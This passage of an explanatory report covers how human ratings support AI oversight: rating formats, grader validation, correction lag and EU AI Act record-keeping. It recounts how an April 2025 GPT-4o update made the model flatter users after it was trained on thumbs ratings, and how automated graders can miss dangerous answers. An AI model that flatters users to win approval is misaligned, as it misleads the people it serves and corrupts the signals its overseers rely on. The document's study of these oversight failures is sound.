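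Finer scales carry more information but are harder to use. When one of the researchers tried scales with two to eight levels, the robot learned best with three to seven. That test involved one expert and three training runs per scale, so the exact range is unreliable.

Scoring is not always easier than choosing. Raters can score a one-second clip of a robot at a glance, but the legal rubrics had up to 26 criteria. People in the robot experiment found scoring less frustrating but liked the two formats equally. One participant preferred choosing because it was more challenging, which matters if bored raters stop paying attention.

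### Ratings on request and ratings that people volunteer

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of collecting thumbs ratings in a virtual-reality workshop. People sorted crates alongside a humanoid robot and rated whether it kept enough distance from the person and the other robots. For 21 people, the rating question appeared after every third crate the robot delivered. The other 23 could open it whenever they liked. Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt.

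| | Requested ratings | Volunteered ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share that were positive | 93% | 78% |

People who were asked for ratings gave more of them, but people who volunteered ratings gave about twice as many negative ones (the averages imply roughly 1.2 per person, compared with 0.6). The volunteered ratings were also a much better match for people's later reports of how safe they had felt. The groups did not differ credibly in mental workload or in time spent per rating, so the extra ratings took little effort but were also less informative.

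Timing probably explains much of this. Someone who volunteers feedback can object just after the robot comes too close. The automatic question appeared after the robot had delivered a crate, when an earlier fright might no longer have seemed relevant. Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge that this timing may have encouraged positive answers. The question's wording may have too, because the robots always stopped before a collision and so technically kept a "sufficient" distance. A fairer comparison would trigger some rating requests at random moments and others after close encounters.

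The robot did not learn from any of these ratings, so the experiment can't show which kind would have trained it better. The researchers also excluded four people who gave no ratings, and a system that relies on volunteers would learn nothing from people like them.

Volunteered ratings are also harder to interpret over a long period, because trainers who rate less and less may be either satisfied or tired. Occasionally asking for a rating could help to tell which. A satisfied trainer should answer positively except when the robot makes an obvious mistake, while a tired one might click the thumbs up regardless of what the robot did. The developer could test this by having the robot repeat an error the trainer objected to on the first day, then letting anyone who misses it take a break before trying again.

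## How do rating records affect human oversight?

People use ratings to oversee AI systems in at least three ways: to decide whether to release a model, to review a system already in use, and to check whether an automated grader judges outputs as people would. For example, the makers of the robot in the virtual workshop could have used people's ratings to decide whether it was ready for a real workshop. The table shows what goes wrong when a rating is late, missing or unexplained.

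| Use | Late rating | Missing rating | Unexplained rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release decision | The model launches before the warning arrives | A fault that nobody looked for seems not to exist | Managers can't tell a serious concern from a dislike of the style |
| Review in use | More people meet the fault before anyone fixes it | A change in who gives ratings looks like a change in the system | Engineers know that something is wrong but not what to fix |
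| Check on a grader | The labels describe an older model's outputs | Nobody knows how often the grader misses rare faults | Nobody can tell whether the grader or the person misread the criterion |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April 2025, attributes this to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published three days later, gives a more complicated explanation.

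ChatGPT's training combines several rewards, including ones for being correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward makes up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores 0.88 and the flattering one 0.74. At 50%, the candid answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.80. The scores are equal at 37.5%, so several small changes could together reverse which answer training favours, even if none would alone. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and neither account includes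 a test of the same update without the thumbs reward.

Other human ratings show only a weak preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to compare preferred and rejected answers in three public datasets. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user deserved agreement. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while in Community Alignment the less agreeable answer was preferred more often, by 2.3 points.

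None of these datasets contains ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they can't show what went wrong in April 2025. They suggest that the danger depends on who gives the ratings and what the conversations are about. A thumbs up for an agreeable answer is harmless if the user was right, but a developer can only tell whether the user was right if someone recorded it.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automatic tests, had experts try the model, and ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the model. Some experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of the launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy, and the experts' testing did not explicitly cover it.

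OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked, because its measures included thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the update. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model does better in both training and the test.

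The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. To reduce the problem, OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then announced that it would block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to experts' hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. RLHS, which trains on ratings given after simulated consequences, has a similar aim.

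### Would a better record have stopped the launch?

OpenAI doesn't describe how its testers recorded their concerns, so it is hard to know how much a better record would have added. An invented entry shows what one might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Candidate 3, tested 16 April |
| Prompt | User plans to lend their savings to someone they met last week |
| Concern | The model praised the user's generosity and didn't mention the risk |
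| Criterion | Nothing on the list fits |
| Possible seriousness | High |
| Had the tester seen the A/B results? | No |

If three testers had independently made entries like this, someone could have written 100 prompts about bad plans and compared the new model's answers with the old one's. Managers would then have had a number to weigh against the A/B results. The last field matters because a tester who knows that users love the new version may doubt their own impression and not record it.

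Recording a concern doesn't ensure that anyone will act on it. OpenAI's managers knew that some testers were uneasy and launched anyway. Better notes also wouldn't have shown how many users would receive harmful answers, or whether the harm would last. Some testers may have been unable to explain what bothered them.

Hindsight bias is another reason for caution, because OpenAI wrote its accounts after the update had failed, when the testers' warnings probably looked more important than they had before. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The comment "slightly off" deserved far more weight in deciding whether to stop this update if testers had said it only about this one than if they had said it about all five. To find out which was the case, OpenAI would need dated notes from every launch, including the successful ones.

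### Checking an automated grader against people

Developers often use a model to grade outputs because people are slower and more expensive. To validate the grader, people label a sample of outputs, the grader labels the same outputs without seeing the human labels, and someone counts the grader's errors in each direction.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues validated their grader in two stages. First, three of the researchers labelled 299 answers independently, discussed their disagreements and finalised their labels. The grader matched the majority label on 275 answers (92%). In the second stage, it matched five experts' agreed labels on 92.9% of 99 other examples, none of which had appeared in its instructions. These are good results, but the first set of labels came from people who had helped design the test, and discussing the disagreements may have moved some raters towards the majority.

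The direction of a grader's errors determines what it is good for. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, a grader agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. Another 10.8% were answers that people had accepted and the grader rejected, and only 0.9% were answers that people had rejected and the grader accepted. People accepted 72% of the answers and the grader accepted 62%, so it made the system look about ten points worse than it was but let few bad answers through.

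Agreement also varies by criterion. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), people and a model judged explanations of why computer programs failed. They agreed 74% to 88% of the time on whether an explanation identified the cause and helped with a fix, but only about 58% of the time on whether it was brief enough.

Disagreement among raters about brevity is rarely dangerous, but an overall figure can hide much worse failures. Suppose people check 1,000 answers about descaling a kettle and fail 20% of them. Of those 200 answers, 190 left something out and 10 told the user to mix vinegar with bleach, which releases chlorine gas.

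| People's verdict | Number of answers | Grader agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 800 | 749 |
| Fail: incomplete | 190 | 150 |
| Fail: dangerous | 10 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **900** |

The grader agrees with people 90% of the time, yet it passes nine of the ten answers that could poison someone. Correcting those nine errors would raise overall agreement only to 90.9%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would rise only from 0.69 to 0.72, so it also does little to reveal the errors.

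The relevant measure is sensitivity, the share of dangerous answers that the grader catches, which here is 10%. The developer can calculate it only if the database records why people failed each answer. If the database recorded only "pass" or "fail", the developer would see that the grader caught 151 of the 200 bad answers, or about 76%, and might think that was good enough.

Ten dangerous answers are also too few to show that a grader works. A grader that caught all ten could still plausibly miss a quarter of such answers in future. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than 5%, a developer would need about 60 dangerous examples and no misses, which means labelling around 6,000 random answers. Searching for dangerous answers or writing them deliberately takes less work. However, searching only among answers the grader has flagged won't work, because those include none of its misses.

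A grader can be accurate overall and still give the wrong result when developers compare two models. Suppose both models give dangerous advice in 10% of their answers, but one phrases it more subtly. If the grader catches 90% of the blunt advice and 60% of the subtle advice, the measured rates will be 9% and 6%, and the subtler model will look safer.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports that an automatic pipeline for flagging model outputs made uneven errors across experimental conditions. A reference rater agreed with the pipeline's flags 79% of the time in one condition and 96% in another. The reference rater was itself a language model, and the paper warns that agreement between automated judges does not replace an independent rating study. To compare two models safely, developers need human labels for outputs from both.

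People also need to repeat the check whenever the model, the grader or the criteria change. They can relabel some anchor items each time to separate changes in the grader from changes in their own standards. The human labels may also have faults, such as halo effects in criterion scores, so it is better to ask a chemist than to count raters' votes on a question like whether vinegar and bleach are safe to mix.

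### Reviewing a system in use

After a model launches, reviewers usually depend on the ratings users choose to give. Sharma and colleagues found that among the Claude conversations that users had rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk of distorting people's beliefs, values or actions appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more, so the researchers did not attribute the rise to the models. Checking a random sample of all conversations every month, rated or not, would rule out a change in who leaves ratings as an explanation.

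After a reviewer finds a fault, the system may keep repeating it for some time. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines correction lag as the time from a human correction until the system consistently gives corrected answers to related questions. If a reviewer adds rinsing to an answer about descaling a kettle, the lag ends only when the system also consistently mentions rinsing in answers to related questions, such as how to remove white crust from a kettle.

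Bang and colleagues studied retrieval-augmented systems, which look up documents before they answer. Retraining such a system can take a long time. Their alternative, PatchRAG, stores each correction with the question and supporting text. When a similar question comes up, PatchRAG adds the correction to the model's prompt, so the correction can take effect as soon as someone saves it.

After the corrections, PatchRAG's average score on three sets of factual questions rose from 52.6 to 62.3, while the score of RAFT, which retrains the model, rose from 52.5 to 57.3. Stopping RAFT's training early reduced the lag but made its answers much less accurate.

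These results probably overstate PatchRAG's performance. GPT-4 wrote the "expert" corrections for rephrased versions of the test questions, so the system always had a relevant correction to find. The experiments also measured lag as the time until the system was ready to use the corrections, and measured accuracy separately. To find its true correction lag, a company would have to keep asking related questions until the answers were reliably right.

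Corrections without an explanation helped much less. In one test, Bang and colleagues stored the question and some supporting text but not the correct answer, which is a little like a thumbs down with no comment. On two of the three question sets, scores fell below their level before any expert correction, from 36.2 to 33.2 and from 44.8 to 37.1.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a quick, partial fix, then restored the old model, which fixed the problem completely. Restoring the old model took about two days from when OpenAI recognised the problem. Correction lag leaves out the time before OpenAI recognised it. Testers had raised concerns before the launch, so a full record would need the date of the first warning as well as the dates of the decision and the fix.

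### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some record-keeping for high-risk AI systems, which include many used for biometric identification or recruitment. As of December 2026, these requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in its Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

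The European Commission's *Article 10*, as amended, requires developers to use suitable practices for annotating and labelling data, state their assumptions about what the data measure, and look for gaps and harmful biases. A company that trained a high-risk system on thumbs ratings would presumably have to state whether it took a thumbs up to mean that an answer was correct or only that the user liked it. Annex IV, also published by the Commission, requires technical documentation to cover labelling procedures where relevant. But Article 10 does not mention rater IDs, time stamps or repeated ratings, so a company could probably comply without keeping enough information to measure rater drift.

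Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Under Article 19, providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly data protection laws, provide otherwise.

These logs differ from records of human judgements. The table shows what each might contain after a recruiter overrides a system's score for a job application.

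| | Log of the system's operation | Record of the recruiter's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 42 out of 100 | 75 out of 100 |
| Time | System scored at 10:14, recruiter overrode at 10:16 | Recruiter decided before seeing the system's score |
| Reason | None | The system gave no credit for work abroad |

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must identify the people who verified the results, but the article does not require the logs to include their reasons.

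The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for some police, border, migration and asylum uses.

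Operation logs are a poor way to detect automation bias. If a recruiter accepts 98 of 100 recommendations, the system may be excellent or the recruiter may have stopped checking. An employer could find out more by having the recruiter judge a random sample of applications before seeing the system's recommendations. If the recruiter disagrees with 20% of the recommendations in that sample but overrides only 2% in normal use, the recruiter is probably deferring to the system. Some deference may be sensible, so someone should also check whether the recruiter or the system was right. Similarly, when two people confirm a face match, a log with both names does not show whether the second person looked at the faces or only at the first person's answer.

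### Privacy, paperwork and writing for the record

The fields that make ratings traceable can also reveal private information about raters. A rater's ID, working hours, ethnicity and written reasons could together identify them, especially if they were, for example, the project's only cardiologist. Their judgments of hundreds of sensitive answers may also reveal their political or religious views.

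Identifying raters by random ID instead of name offers some protection. If the company that hires the raters keeps the names separately, the developer can still measure drift and test-retest consistency. Sensitive details such as ethnicity are harder to handle. The 2026 regulation allows developers to process them to find and correct harmful biases, but only when other data won't do and with strict limits on access. Developers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Deletion protects people, but an auditor may be unable to repeat the analysis two years later.

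Fast corrections also create a privacy risk. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that stored feedback may contain private information. PatchRAG adds that feedback to the prompts for later questions, so if someone mentioned their medical history in a correction, the system could repeat it to a stranger.

Record-keeping also takes time. If each written reason takes 30 seconds, 10,000 ratings require an extra 83 hours. The developer could instead ask for reasons on all serious complaints and a random sample of the rest. If that came to 10% of ratings, it would take about eight hours. Software can log times and model versions automatically, with no work from raters. In its 2026 regulation, the EU acknowledged that the cost of compliance was heavier than expected, partly because technical standards were late, and let smaller companies use a simplified documentation form.

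Reviewers who know their comments are recorded may also choose words that will look good to a manager, a regulator or a court. There seems to be little direct evidence of how often this happens in AI oversight, but reviewers have an incentive to do it. Someone who approves a model that later causes harm may be blamed even if the decision was reasonable, because people tend to judge decisions by their results (outcome bias). The safest course for the reviewer is to raise vague concerns about every model, which makes the concerns useless for deciding which one to stop.

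If a strict form requires testers to name a criterion and prove the fault before filing a concern, they may never record that an output "felt slightly off". OpenAI's experience suggests that a form should have room for concerns testers can't yet explain, along with the outputs that prompted them. Companies could also keep these notes out of performance reviews, so that testers have less to lose by being honest. They couldn't promise complete secrecy, though, because investigators may need the notes if the system harms someone.
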